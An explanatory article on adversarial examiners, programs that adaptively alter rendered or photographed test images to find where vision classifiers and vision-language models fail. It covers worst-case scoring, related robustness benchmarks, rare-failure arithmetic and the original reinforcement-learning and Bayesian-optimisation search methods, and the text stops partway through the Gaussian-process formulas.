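# Adversarial examiners that alter test images to find the weaknesses of vision models

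## What is an adversarial examiner?

An adversarial examiner is a program that tests a vision model by trying to make it fail. It uses the model's earlier answers to choose or alter the next image. The right answer has to stay the same for a person, as when a lamp is shown under a stronger light. Shu, Liu and colleagues introduced the name in *Identifying Model Weakness with Adversarial Examiner* (2020) and tried the method on computer-rendered pictures of everyday objects. Software engineers have since built the same kind of program for the large commercial models of 2025 and 2026, usually calling the method search-based testing.

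An adversarial examiner adapts its tests to the vision model being tested and searches for the conditions under which that model does worst. The usual method instead tests every model on the same fixed set of labelled images and reports the percentage each one labels correctly.

### What a vision model outputs

An image classifier takes the pixels of a picture and outputs a number between 0 and 1 for each class on its list. The numbers add up to 1, and researchers read them as probabilities, such as 0.86 for "lamp" and 0.05 for "bowl". The class with the highest probability is the model's answer. Many classifiers use the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. An answer can be wrong even when its probability is high. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, produced pictures that look like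 noise to a person but that classifiers assign to a class with a probability above 0.9.

A vision-language model (VLM) takes an image and a text, such as a question, and answers in text. To score the written answers, Saxena, Suglia and Minervini (2026), in *VLM-RobustBench*, ask multiple-choice questions, extract the chosen option from the model's reply and mark it right or wrong. The model's accuracy is the share of answers it gets right. If a model answers 900 of 1,000 questions correctly, its accuracy is 90%, regardless of which 100 it missed.

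An adversarial examiner searches for failures using a loss, a number that rises as the model's answer gets worse. If it only marked answers right or wrong, it couldn't tell where the model was getting weaker while still answering correctly. Shu and colleagues use the negative of the probability the model gives to the true class, so a confident right answer has a loss of −0.86 and a bad answer has a higher loss of −0.13. Commercial VLMs often don't provide probabilities, in which case testers compute a graded score from the answers themselves. Sorokin and Friedl (2026), in *Search-based Testing of Vision Language Models for In-Car Scene Understanding*, ask several questions about one picture and compute the weighted share of right answers. Weissl, Breitembach and Stocco (2026), in *Search-Based Testing of Modality Sensitivity in Vision Language Models*, ask the model to draw a box around an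 object and measure how much that box overlaps with the correct one. Both methods are black-box testing, which uses only a model's inputs and outputs.

### How the search proceeds

The examiner starts from a seed, which may be an object, a scene or a photograph. The tester decides beforehand which changes the examiner may make to the seed. This set of permitted changes is the alteration space, written S. It should contain only answer-preserving changes, after which a person would still give the same correct answer. The examiner picks an alteration from S, applies it to the seed, shows the resulting image to the model under test and records the loss. It then uses all the losses recorded for that seed to pick the next alteration. It repeats this until it has used up its query budget, which is the number of images it may show the model.

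For example, the seed could be a three-dimensional computer model of a lamp, and S could contain only the strength of the light and the position of the camera. The figures below are invented.

| Query | Light | Camera | Probability of "lamp" | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | medium | from the side | 0.86 | −0.86 |
| 2 | medium | from above | 0.80 | −0.80 |
| 3 | strong | from the side | 0.45 | −0.45 |
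| 4 | very strong | from above | 0.13 | −0.13 |

Moving the camera in query 2 lowers the probability only slightly. In query 3 the examiner puts the camera back and turns up the light, and the probability drops by almost half. Changing the light seems more promising, so query 4 turns it up further and also uses the camera position from query 2. The model now answers "bowl", although a person would still see the lamp in the fourth picture. A program that chose its settings at random would have had no reason to follow up on query 3. Shu and colleagues show a real case in which random pictures of one lamp gave an average probability of about 80%, while their examiner moved towards strong lighting, where the model did much worse.

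The table also shows the difference between two ways of scoring. An average-case score is the model's performance averaged over images drawn at random. A worst-case score takes the model's performance on the most damaging alteration that S allows for each seed, then averages those results over the seeds. For this lamp, the worst result found is 0.13. The mean of the four probabilities, 0.56, is neither kind of score, because the examiner was searching for bad conditions rather than drawing pictures at random. The true worst may be lower than 0.13, since a fifth query might have found a lower probability. A short search therefore tends to overestimate the model's worst-case performance.

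A rule, a person or another model must also decide the correct answer for each altered image. Testers call whatever fills this role the oracle. In the lamp example, a rule is enough as long as S excludes light so strong that the picture turns white.

Sorokin and Friedl's program is a current example of this loop. It renders the inside of a car, varies the driver's pose, the luggage, the seat belt and the lighting, and tests models such as GPT-5-Chat and Gemini 2.5 Flash with questions about the scene. It then makes new scenes from those that produced poor answers, either by changing a single feature or by recombining the features of two scenes. Some changes, such as unfastening the seat belt, alter the right answer, but the program has a record of the new answer because it composed the scene. The search produced failures at up to ten times the rate of randomly composed scenes.

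### The exam and the interview

Shu and colleagues compare a fixed test set to a standardised exam and their examiner to an interviewer. Everyone who sits the exam answers the same questions, so the questions have to cover the subject broadly. An interviewer can start with general topics and ask more about any that draw a hesitant answer. In a Turing test, a human judge tries to tell a machine from a person by conversation. Shu and colleagues add that a machine could replace this judge if the questions came from a fixed list.

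Adversarial examiners also share a drawback with interviews. Candidates who had different interviews are harder to rank than candidates who sat the same paper, and two models tested by an adversarial examiner will generally have received different images. The models can still be tested with the same seeds, alteration space and query budget. Unlike a human interviewer, who may move to a new question, the examiner keeps the lamp and its correct label and changes only the circumstances.

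*FuzzingRL* (Xu, Mao and colleagues, 2026) is closer to a literal interview. Xu, Mao and colleagues argue that fixed benchmarks make little use of the failures they record, and they train a question-writing model on the wrong answers of the model under test. Over four rounds of training, the accuracy of the VLM Qwen2.5-VL-32B on the generated questions fell from 86.58% to 65.53%. But the feedback loop mostly adapts the wording of the questions, so it reveals less about the model's vision than a loop that adapts the picture.

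### Tests that resemble it

Three older kinds of test also set out to show where vision models break, and readers often meet them under similar names.

**Pixel perturbations** are small, often invisible changes to pixel values, computed to cause an error. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues discovered them by searching for the smallest change to an image that would make a network mislabel it. They succeeded with every network and every image they tried. In one set of examples, the network labelled all the altered pictures "ostrich".

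Researchers normally limit the size of the change. A common limit for small colour pictures is 8/255, so no colour value may move by more than 8 steps on a scale from 0 to 255. Within that limit, Salvatore and colleagues report a network whose accuracy falls from 94.78% to 0%. They add that after more than a decade of work, no network comes near human vision at withstanding such changes. Malik (2026), in *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models*, describes the same vulnerability in language models that accept images.

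Such a test can establish that an error exists very close to a given image, but not what happens when someone switches on a second light or walks round the object, because those changes alter most pixels by much more than the limit allows. The result is also hard to act on, because for a picture of 32 by 32 pixels it consists of 3,072 tiny numbers that do not correspond to any condition such as "strong light from above". According to Shu and colleagues, the difference is that a pixel search starts from the unaltered image and stays near it, whereas their examiner may start anywhere in S. This difference is less clear for examiners that work on existing photographs. Weissl and colleagues, for instance, start close to the original picture and penalise large changes, but they search through changes that have names, such as fog, blur and compression.

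**Corruption benchmarks** apply the same list of distortions to every model. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) introduced the best known, ImageNet-C, which applies 15 types of noise, blur, weather and digital damage to ImageNet photographs at five strengths each. Hendrycks and Dietterich describe it as a measure of average-case performance, in contrast to worst-case changes tailored to one classifier. Saxena and colleagues tested 11 recent VLMs in the same way, using 133 settings. Strong darkening lowered the models' scores by 1.6 percentage points on average, a mild frosted-glass blur lowered them by 8.1, and the worst distortions lowered them by up to 34.

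Results like these identify a specific weakness and make it easier to compare models fairly than an adaptive search does. They don't cover alteration strengths between the chosen levels or combinations missing from the list. The lowest accuracy across the 133 settings, which Saxena and colleagues also report, is not a worst-case score. If blur defeats a model on only half of the photographs and fog defeats it on only the other half, accuracy is 50% under each setting, but the worst-case score is zero because every photograph has an alteration that defeats the model.

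A model that withstands random damage can still fail when an examiner searches for changes that cause errors. Szegedy and colleagues added so much random noise to handwritten digits that people could hardly read them. A network still classified 51% of these correctly, but it got none right when the digits had a much smaller, computed perturbation. *Are Adversarial Robustness and Common Perturbation Robustness Independent Attributes?* (2019) cites proofs that a network can withstand random noise and remain open to adversarial attack. Fixed distortions have another problem, which grows with the size of the training data. Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) point out in *LAION-C* that images collected from the web already include blurred and heavily compressed ones. A model may therefore score well on ImageNet-C only because its training data included these distortions.

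**Collections of hard photographs** contain unaltered pictures on which models do badly. Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues built ImageNet-A in *Natural Adversarial Examples* (2019) by downloading photographs from the web, deleting those that the classifier ResNet-50 recognised, and choosing clear pictures from the rest by hand. They kept 80 of 81,413 dragonfly photographs. DenseNet-121, a classifier not used in the selection, got about 2% of the 7,500 final images right, compared with an estimated 90% for people. *Complementary datasets to COCO for object detection* (2022) reports that performance was about 40–45% lower on ObjectNet, a set of 50,000 photographs in 313 categories, than on ImageNet.

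These collections are good evidence that models fail on real pictures, because their images are neither rendered nor digitally edited. But they reflect the weaknesses of the models of their day. The largest model in *Perception Encoder* (2025) scores 92.6% on ImageNet-A and 88.2% on ObjectNet, and both collections are fixed, so they can't be adapted to find what that model still gets wrong. It is also difficult to tell from a single hard photograph why the model failed, since there is no easy version of the same scene for comparison.

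A model can be marked wrong because the image's label is wrong. In *Hard or Mislabeled?*, Guo (2026) applied filters of this kind to 50,000 ImageNet photographs that people had relabelled. All 66 classifiers in the main comparison were marked wrong on the same 1,892 photographs. Of those with a clear new annotation, 61% had originally been mislabelled, compared with 11.1% of the whole set. Careful selection by hand seems to help, since Guo puts the share of wrong labels in ImageNet-A at 10%, no higher than in ImageNet itself. An examiner can avoid much of this problem by using only seed images that the model already classifies correctly, but it must then check that altering an image hasn't changed the correct answer.

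### The tester's aim and the attacker's

Testers and attackers use many of the same search methods, and the word "adversarial" comes from research on attacks, but their aims differ. Someone trying to get a forbidden picture past an automatic filter needs only one image that works, and does not care why it works or how common such images are. A tester wants to know under which conditions the model fails, how often it fails, and where it performs well.

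If a model fails on five hundred pictures of one lamp in the same glare, an attacker has five hundred successes, but a tester has found only one failure mode, which is a describable condition under which the model fails repeatedly. An examiner that only tries to increase the model's loss can easily use its whole search budget on that one condition. Sorokin and Friedl therefore also reward their program for scenes that differ from those it has already tried.

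Testers also have more reason to worry about false alarms than attackers do. Duan, Lin and Yang (2026) write in *VLTest* that attacks maximise their success rate within a limit on the perturbation, whereas they want to find failures for which they have confirmed the correct answer and can name the cause. Their program alters the image, the question or both, and an automatic check confirmed 81.7% of the apparent failures. In the rest, the alteration might have changed the correct answer or spoiled the input, or the model's reply might have been right. Weissl and colleagues likewise want a profile of each model instead of one failure rate, because two models that fail equally often may do so for different reasons. In their tests, Qwen3-VL-4B was more sensitive to changes in the instruction than in the picture, while Kimi-VL failed under both and often returned malformed output.

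## Why can a model pass a fixed test and still fail on similar images?

Alan Yuille and Chenxi Liu, who later helped propose the adversarial examiner, argued in *Deep Nets* (2018) that no fixed test set can be large enough to establish that a vision model works. They reached this view by counting the images that a model might have to deal with. The paper is an opinion piece about deep networks, the many-layered neural networks behind nearly all modern vision models.

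### Counting the possible images

An image depends on many factors at once, such as the position of the camera, the lighting and the texture of the object. Yuille and Liu describe a simple graphics program that needs 13 numbers to draw a single object. If each number can take 1,000 values, the program can draw 1,000^13, or 10^39, different images. A person sees about 10^9 images a year, at 30 per second. Scenes with several objects that partly cover one another would allow far more than 10^39 images.

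Standard testing assumes that the training and test images are random draws from the same distribution, and that there are enough of them to represent it. Yuille and Liu object that the space of possible images is too large for any collection to represent. A model can therefore do well on the test set and badly in parts of the space that the test set doesn't cover.

A thousand values per factor is a high estimate. A camera that circles an object in 1,000 steps moves about a third of a degree each time, so most neighbouring pictures would look identical. But even 10 values per factor give 10^13 images, and a model that processed 1,000 images a second would take over 300 years to finish. Three values per factor give a manageable 1.6 million images, but such a coarse grid would miss failures that occur only in a narrow range of angles or light levels. The number of possible images therefore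 matters most if failures are small and scattered.

A random sample of 10,000 images estimates a model's average accuracy to within about one percentage point, whether it comes from a million possible images or from 10^39. The size of the space therefore does not by itself make an average-case score wrong. But the sample cannot rule out small regions where the model nearly always fails.

Real test sets are not random samples either. Yuille and Liu give results for detecting a sofa in a computer-rendered room from 14 viewpoints. The detector's average precision, a score between 0 and 1, ranged from 0.10 to 1.00. The mean over all viewpoints was 0.60, but the five steepest views, from 60 degrees above the horizontal, averaged only 0.29. Without those five, the detector would have scored 0.77. Yuille and Liu suggest that the training photographs favoured certain viewpoints, and a test set collected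 in the same way would share that bias.

Shu and colleagues give a driving example of a related problem. Suppose a test set contains 1 million images of normal road conditions, in which the car should keep going, and one image with a baby in front of the car. A program that never brakes scores 99.9999%, because the one critical image has almost no weight in the average. In practice, the test set may not include such an image at all. Yuille and Liu note that the datasets used to train autonomous vehicles almost never contain babies sitting in the road.

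### The chance of hitting a small failure region

Suppose a model always fails in a region that covers 0.1% of the alteration space and succeeds everywhere else. Its average accuracy is 99.9%, only 0.1 percentage points below that of a perfect model. One random image misses the region with probability 0.999, so the chance that 1,000 random images hit it at least once is

1 − (1 − 0.001)^1000 ≈ 63%.

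More than a third of such tests would give the model a perfect score. The odds get worse quickly as the region shrinks.

| Share of the space where the model fails | Loss of average accuracy | Chance that 1,000 random images hit it | Images needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 point | over 99.9% | about 300 |
| 0.1% | 0.1 points | 63% | about 3,000 |
| 0.01% | 0.01 points | 10% | about 30,000 |
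| 0.0001% | 0.0001 points | 0.1% | about 3 million |

A single hit doesn't help the tester much, because it looks like any other isolated mistake. If it takes at least three hits to notice a pattern, 1,000 random images have only an 8% chance of including that many from the 0.1% region. Real models also make mistakes elsewhere. A model with 90% accuracy will get about 100 of the 1,000 images wrong, and that number varies by about 10 from sample to sample, so one extra error would not stand out.

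A model receives far more inputs in use than a fixed test contains. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* makes this point about text models, whose test sets usually contain hundreds to thousands of queries, while deployed systems process billions a day. At a billion inputs a day, a failure rate of 0.1% produces a million failures a day.

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) also proposes a way to estimate rare failures without observing them. The method gives every test query a continuous risk score and extrapolates from the highest scores in a small sample to those in a larger one. When it used 900 queries to predict the risk at 90,000, 86% of its forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten of the true value. The method could in principle also work with the graded losses of a vision model. But *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) points out that such forecasts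 can be wrong when deployment includes a rare kind of input that the test set lacks. The baby in the road is such an input, so extrapolating from a million normal images would not reveal that the car fails to brake.

### Changes that are harmless one at a time

Testers can try to avoid testing every combination of factors by testing each factor separately. Thirteen factors with 1,000 values each then require only 13,000 images. This works if a model that handles each change alone also handles the changes together.

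In *M3-Test*, Wan and Wang (2026) checked this assumption on four vision-language models. They took 1,500 questions about photographs and prepared five kinds of image change, such as blur and altered brightness, and five kinds of wording change, such as typing errors, each at four strengths. They ran every model on all 40 single changes and all 400 combinations of one image change with one wording change.

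Qwen2.5-VL-7B answered 540 questions correctly in their original form and under each of 40 single changes. On these questions, it failed only 0.5% of the tests that combined changes, but the failures were spread across 29% of the questions. For the newer Qwen3-VL-8B, the figures were 0.4% and 26%. In one case, Qwen2.5-VL correctly answered "Black" when the picture was slightly blurred, and again when the question contained misread characters like those text-scanning software produces. It answered "Brown" when both changes were applied together.

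On average, an affected question failed under about 7 of its 400 combinations, so testing one random combination per question would usually miss the problem. Testing only the strongest changes would miss some failures too. Of the questions that also passed all 25 combinations at maximum strength, 14% for Qwen2.5-VL and 11% for Qwen3-VL failed under some other combination. One reason is that Wan and Wang generated each strength separately, so a strong set of typing errors may change different letters from a mild one.

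Most of these failures were real. About 90% recurred when Wan and Wang ran the two Qwen models again, and a manual review of 71 failures supported 57 of them. But the models have at most 8 billion parameters, and larger ones may do better. Half of every combination is a change to the text, so the results are better evidence about combinations in general than about vision alone.

### Errors close to correct answers

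Theoretical work on simple data suggests that a model's failures can lie close to almost every input it classifies correctly, rather than in large, separate regions that a moderately fine grid of test images would find. Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, trained a network to tell apart points on two spheres in 500 dimensions, one inside the other, with radii of 1 and 1.3. The network made no errors on 20 million random test points, but a search that moved along the surface of a sphere, so that the right answer never changed, still found errors. On the inner sphere, these errors were an average distance of 0.18 from the starting point, whereas the closest two of 10,000 random points were 1.25 apart.

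Gilmer and colleagues also proved a limit that applies to any model of these data. If a model has accuracy p on the inner sphere in n dimensions, the average distance from a random point to the nearest error is at most about

Φ⁻¹(p) / √n,

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. For 99% accuracy in 500 dimensions this gives 2.33 / 22.4, or about 0.10. Doubling the distance would require the error rate to fall from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 600,000. The reason is that nearly all of the surface of a high-dimensional sphere lies close to its equator, wherever one draws the equator. Even if all the errors sit together in a cap around one pole, a cap that holds 1% of the surface extends almost to the equator and so comes close to most other points.

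Photographs are not spread evenly over a sphere, and *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on deep learning theory, treats the result as a warning about geometry, not as proof that robustness on real images is impossible.

In *Adversarial examples within the training distribution*, Madan, Pfister and colleagues (2021) looked for the same effect in pictures of objects. They wanted failures on images that could have appeared in the model's training data, without added noise or unusual conditions. To find them, they wrote CMA-Search, which builds on an older optimisation method, the covariance matrix adaptation evolution strategy.

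CMA-Search starts from the camera settings of an image that the model classifies correctly. It randomly draws a batch of new settings around them and renders an image for each. If the model misclassifies any of these images, the search stops. Otherwise, it keeps the settings for which the model gave the correct class the lowest probability. It then moves the centre of the next batch towards those settings and stretches the batch in the directions that lowered the probability. For images, it repeats this for at most 15 rounds. This black-box search works with as few as three adjustable numbers, a case in which Madan and colleagues found that gradient-based searches struggled.

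The researchers first tried CMA-Search on artificial data with two classes. Every coordinate of a point lay between −10 and 10 for one class and between 20 and 40 for the other, so a threshold on a single coordinate separates the classes perfectly. The networks were over 99% accurate, but CMA-Search found a misclassified point near almost every correctly classified one, and these misclassified points were within the range of the training data.

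More training data eventually helped, but the amount required grew steeply with the number of dimensions. Going from 20 to 100 dimensions raised it almost 100-fold, and in 500 dimensions even 10 million points were not enough. Near the required amount, robustness depended heavily on chance. Madan and colleagues retrained one robust network, which had used 100,000 points in 20 dimensions, changing one source of randomness at a time. With freshly drawn training data, the search found failures from only 8% of starting points. With the original data but new random initial weights, it found them from 99%. Two networks with the same design, training data and near-perfect test accuracy can therefore differ greatly in how easily a search finds their failures.

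Retraining on the failures did not help. Using 100-dimensional data, Madan and colleagues added 20,000 failures to 100,000 ordinary training points, and the search still found failures from every starting point. They attribute this to the failures already belonging to the training distribution, so that adding them only makes the training set slightly larger. The result counts against Shu and colleagues' hope that an examiner's findings will help improve the next version of a model. But it is one experiment on artificial data, and retraining may still work for a specific weakness such as strong light.

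For the main experiment, Madan and colleagues rendered about half a million images of objects from 11 categories, such as chairs and cars, with camera and light settings drawn evenly from fixed ranges. The test images used the same ranges. The table shows each model's accuracy on new images of the training objects, the share of correctly classified starting images from which CMA-Search found a failure, and the average size of the change as a percentage of the permitted range.

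| Model | Accuracy | Failure found by moving the camera | Mean camera change | Failure found by changing the light | Mean light change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 75% | 71% | 1.83% | 42% | 6.52% |
| ResNet18, pretrained | 76% | 58% | 1.79% | 36% | 5.36% |
| Anti-aliased network | 82% | 45% | 2.32% | 40% | 7.03% |
| Truly shift-invariant network | 80% | 53% | 2.22% | 25% | 6.72% |
| ViT | 58% | 85% | 1.34% | 65% | 4.63% |
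| DeiT | 63% | 85% | 1.27% | 51% | 4.54% |
| DeiT, distilled | 64% | 86% | 1.22% | 55% | 4.49% |

A change of 1.83% of the range is much smaller than the gaps in any practical grid, so these results support the view that failures are small and scattered. They are harder to reconcile with the view that a model fails across whole regions. When Madan and colleagues plotted the settings of misclassified images, they found no clear pattern, and the errors seemed spread over all camera positions.

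However, the models' accuracies are modest. ResNet18 misclassified a quarter of randomly drawn images, so the search had many errors to find, and the least accurate models also failed most often under the search. The artificial data show more clearly that a model can have high accuracy and still fail on similar images. A comparison with random camera movements of the same size would help show how much of the result is due to the search. The sample was also small, with 20 starting images in each of 10 repeats.

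Madan and colleagues attribute the failures to the true boundaries between classes, which they think lie close to most points when data have many dimensions. In the artificial data, the failures formed a continuous zone at the edge of a class. They could not make the same plots for images of objects because the boundary between, for example, a chair and a car is hard to define, so the explanation remains a plausible hypothesis for objects.

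### Medical images and the doubts of 2018

As an exception, Yuille and Liu expected deep networks to do extremely well on medical images, where the context varies little. They gave the example that the pancreas is always very close to the duodenum.

In 2023, *Large-scale pancreatic cancer detection via non-contrast CT and deep learning* compared a system called PANDA with 33 readers from 12 institutions on 291 scans. For the main type of pancreatic cancer, PANDA's sensitivity (the share of cancers it detected) was 34.1 percentage points higher than the readers' average, and its specificity (the share of scans without that cancer that it classified correctly) was 6.3 points higher. Khan, Belhaj and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Artificial Intelligence in Pancreatic Cancer* that they knew of no study showing that using such systems has led to earlier diagnosis or longer survival.

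Even when the context is stable, an average can hide a group of cases on which the model does badly. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) examined a network that detects collapsed lungs on chest X-rays. Its overall AUC, the probability that it ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, was 0.87. The AUC was 0.94 for patients with a chest drain, the tube that doctors insert to treat the condition, and 0.77 for those without one. Four in five of the positive test images showed a drain. The network thus did worse on untreated patients, whose lives may depend on the diagnosis.

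Hospitals also differ from one another. In *Assessing the generalizability of artificial intelligence in radiology*, a systematic review, all six models tested on both internal and outside data did somewhat worse on the outside data. Yuille and Liu's exception therefore holds for anatomy, but not for every difference between patient groups or scanners. Their paper also names cancer diagnosis as a task where testers should pay attention to the worst cases.

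Their doubts about deep networks in general have proved less accurate. In 2018 they described the networks as tools for single tasks and thought it highly unlikely that such methods, as they then stood, could cope with the combinatorial explosion. They expected that vision would also need compositional models, which build objects from parts according to explicit rules. Since then, vision-language models have made it possible for one deep network to answer many kinds of question about an image. Some of the difficulties with crowded scenes remain. On *An Exam for Active Observers*, a set of visual tasks published in July 2026, the strongest system, Anthropic's Fable 5, scored 50.6%, far below the human scores. The models missed a larger share of the objects when there were more to count.

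Better models still need to be searched for failures, because the number of possible images is the same for every model. Higher accuracy makes the remaining failures rarer, so a random sample is less likely to include them, as the arithmetic above shows.

### How much should a rare failure count?

A natural objection to worst-case testing is that rare failures matter little. If a program that sorts holiday photos mislabels one in a thousand, a user with 10,000 photos has ten to correct. Effort spent on those ten errors might do more good elsewhere.

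Robey, Chamon and colleagues (2022), in *Probabilistically Robust Learning*, make a version of this objection about training. Training a model against the worst alteration of every image tends to lower its accuracy on ordinary images, and they argue that it overcompensates for rare events. They propose that a model should withstand most alterations instead of all of them. For an image x with correct answer y, a model h and a random alteration δ, they require

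P[h(x + δ) ≠ y] ≤ ρ,

where ρ is the share of failures that one is willing to tolerate. With ρ at 0, practically any failure counts. With ρ at 1%, a failure region that covers 0.1% of the alterations doesn't count at all. The choice can change a verdict considerably. In the tests by Wan and Wang, a question that failed under 7 of 400 combinations, or 1.75%, would fail at a tolerance of 1% and pass at 2%.

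The objection holds when failures all do similarly little harm, are rare in use, and nobody is deliberately looking for them. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues describe a network that flags abnormal bone X-rays, with an AUC of 0.91 overall but only 0.76 for degenerative joint disease. They considered this gap unlikely to matter to patients because the disease is seldom an important or unexpected finding.

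It fails in the driving example, where one error can outweigh a million correct answers. It also fails when testers assume that alterations filling a small share of the alteration space are equally rare in real life. A low sun directly ahead may take up 0.1% of the possible light settings, but a commuter who drives west in the evening meets it daily. The value of ρ therefore means little unless the tester draws each alteration about as often as it occurs in use. Rare failures can also fall repeatedly on the same cases, as with the untreated patients, so a low overall rate does not protect those affected.

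The tolerance also determines whether a tester needs an adaptive search. For a tolerance of 1%, about 300 random alterations of a seed are enough, since a model that fails on more than 1% of alterations would pass all 300 less than 5% of the time. For a tolerance of one in a million, the tester would need about 3 million images per seed to get the same assurance.

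## How did the first adversarial examiner work, and what did it find?

Shu and colleagues wrote the first adversarial examiner at Johns Hopkins University in 2019 and published it in 2020 at the artificial intelligence conference AAAI. It searched for camera positions and lighting under which two image classifiers failed to recognise computer-rendered objects. On random pictures, the stronger classifier gave the correct class an average probability of 64% to 69%. After 500 rounds of searching, the figure was 13% with one search method and 46% with the other. The methods also differed in how many images they used and which result the researchers recorded, which probably explains part of the gap.

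### The worst-case score

Shu and colleagues use a rendering program, g, to combine a seed z and an alteration s into an image. The table lists the symbols in their formula, with values from the last query of the lamp example.

| Symbol | Meaning | Lamp example |
|---|---|---|
| z | the seed | the 3D model of the lamp |
| S | the alteration space | all permitted settings of light and camera |
| s | one alteration from S | very strong light, camera above |
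| g(z, s) | the image that results from applying s to z | the rendered picture |
| f(g(z, s)) | the model's probabilities for all classes | 0.13 for "lamp", the rest for other classes |
| y(z) | the correct class | "lamp" |
| L | the loss, here minus the probability of the correct class | −0.13 |

A standard test takes N random images x₁ to x_N and averages the loss over them:

average-case score = (1/N) Σᵢ L(f(xᵢ), y(xᵢ))

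The examiner takes N random seeds instead and looks for the worst alteration of each:

worst-case score = (1/N) Σᵢ max over s in S of L(f(g(zᵢ, s)), y(zᵢ))

Suppose there are two seeds, a lamp and a chair, and three permitted alterations. The model's probabilities for the correct class are 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1 on the lamp and 0.9, 0.7 and 0.8 on the chair. The mean of all six is 0.70, so the average-case score is −0.70. The lowest probabilities, 0.1 for the lamp and 0.7 for the chair, have a mean of 0.40, so the worst-case score is −0.40.

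The single worst result in this example is 0.1, and the worst-case score is milder because it averages over seeds. Shu and colleagues point out that the two would be equal if the changes in S could turn any two seeds into the same image. That can't happen when the seeds belong to different classes, because S may contain only changes that preserve the correct answer. If a lamp and a bowl could be turned into the same image, that image would need two correct answers.

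The score for a pixel-perturbation test has almost the same form:

attack score = (1/N) Σᵢ max over δ in Δ of L(f(xᵢ + δ), y(xᵢ))

Here δ is a perturbation of the finished image, and Δ is the set of perturbations within the size limit. The unaltered image corresponds to δ = 0.

### The algorithm

With nine adjustable factors and 100 values for each, S contains 10^18 alterations, so the examiner has to search for the maximum. Shu and colleagues treat both the rendering program and the model under test as black boxes. Their Algorithm 1 runs the same loop as in the lamp example for T rounds on each seed, using a new examiner for each seed that is given only S. It records the loss from the last round and averages these losses over the seeds.

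Each seed gets a new examiner, so if one search finds that glare is a problem for an object, the search on the next object doesn't use that finding. This keeps the results for different seeds independent, but it requires many queries.

The worst-case score is defined as the highest loss, but the algorithm returns the last one. If a fifth query in the lamp example had tried a dim light and produced a probability of 0.70, the algorithm would have recorded 0.70, even though the search had already found a picture with 0.13. Keeping the highest loss seen so far would fix this without extra queries. *Bayesian Optimization applied for accelerated Virtual Validation of the Autonomous Driving Function* (2025) does this in a similar search for dangerous traffic scenarios.

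How much this matters depends on the search method. Shu and colleagues tried two kinds. One gradually settles on conditions that the model handles badly, so it will usually end on an image that the model gets wrong. The other keeps trying unfamiliar conditions and may end on an image that causes no error.

### Reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions, receives a numerical reward for each, and becomes more likely to repeat those that earned high rewards. Here an action is a choice of scene settings, and the reward is the vision model's loss.

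The examiner makes its choices with a recurrent neural network, which handles a sequence one step at a time and carries information forward in a list of numbers called the hidden state. In the first step it outputs a probability for each of 100 possible strengths of a lamp in the scene. The program draws one of these at random according to the probabilities and feeds the choice back into the network. The network then outputs 100 probabilities for the strength of the sun, which may depend on the first choice. After nine steps the alteration is complete. Its overall probability is the product of the nine individual ones:

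P(s) = P(ψ₁) × P(ψ₂ | ψ₁) × … × P(ψ₉ | ψ₁, …, ψ₈)

where ψ₁ is the value chosen for the first factor, and so on. The conditional probabilities allow the examiner to learn combinations. Strong light may cause errors only when the camera is above the object, for example, and a network that chose each factor independently couldn't express this.

*Neural Architecture Search with Reinforcement Learning* (Zoph and Le, 2016) had used this design to create new neural networks. A recurrent network chose the properties of each layer in turn, and its reward was the accuracy of the finished network. Shu's team kept the mechanism but based the reward on the failure of an existing network.

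The training rule is called policy gradient. The examiner draws a batch of B alterations, obtains the reward R of each and changes its own weights θ in the direction

(1/B) Σ_b Σ_c ∇θ log P(ψ_c | earlier choices) × R_b

where b runs over the alterations in the batch and c over the nine factors. The term ∇θ log P is the change in the weights that would make a particular choice more likely. Multiplying it by the reward means that choices followed by a high reward gain more than choices followed by a low one. No one needs to know how the image or the model under test produced the reward.

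A reward that is minus a probability always lies between −1 and 0. Suppose the model is 90% sure of the right answer on one picture and 10% sure on another. The rewards are −0.9 and −0.1, so the rule makes both choices less likely, especially the first. If the model fails completely, the reward is 0 and the rule changes nothing. Over many batches the rule still works, because the harmless choices lose probability fastest and the others gain it. But in a single small batch, a successful choice can lose probability to one the examiner has never tried.

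Zoph and Le avoid this by subtracting a baseline, a running average of earlier rewards. With a baseline of −0.5, the two pictures would count as −0.4 and +0.4, and the rule would make the damaging choice more likely straight away. Subtracting the baseline makes the updates less noisy without changing their expected direction. The formula in the 2019 paper has no baseline and relies on a batch size of 32 to reduce the noise. *PoseExaminer* (2023), an examiner for programs that estimate human body posture, includes a baseline. *Simulated Adversarial Testing of Face Recognition Models* (2021) kept the learned policy but let it choose from a continuous range instead of a list of fixed values.

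### Bayesian optimisation

Bayesian optimisation is a method for finding the highest value of a function that takes a lot of computation to evaluate. It uses the results so far to predict the loss at every setting the examiner hasn't tried, and to estimate how uncertain each prediction is. The predictions take little computation because they don't require a new image.

They come from a Gaussian process, a statistical model that assumes similar settings produce similar losses. A covariance function k expresses how strongly the losses at two settings should be related. Srinivas, Kakade and colleagues (2009), in *Gaussian Process Optimization in the Bandit Setting*, give the formulas for the prediction μ and the squared uncertainty σ² at a setting s:

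μ(s) = k(s)ᵀ (K + ε²I)⁻¹ y

σ²(s) = k(s, s) − k(s)ᵀ (K + ε²I)⁻¹ k(s)

The list y contains the losses observed so far, and K contains the covariances between the settings that produced them. The list k(s) contains the covariances between those settings and s. The term ε² allows for noise in the observations, and I is the identity matrix.

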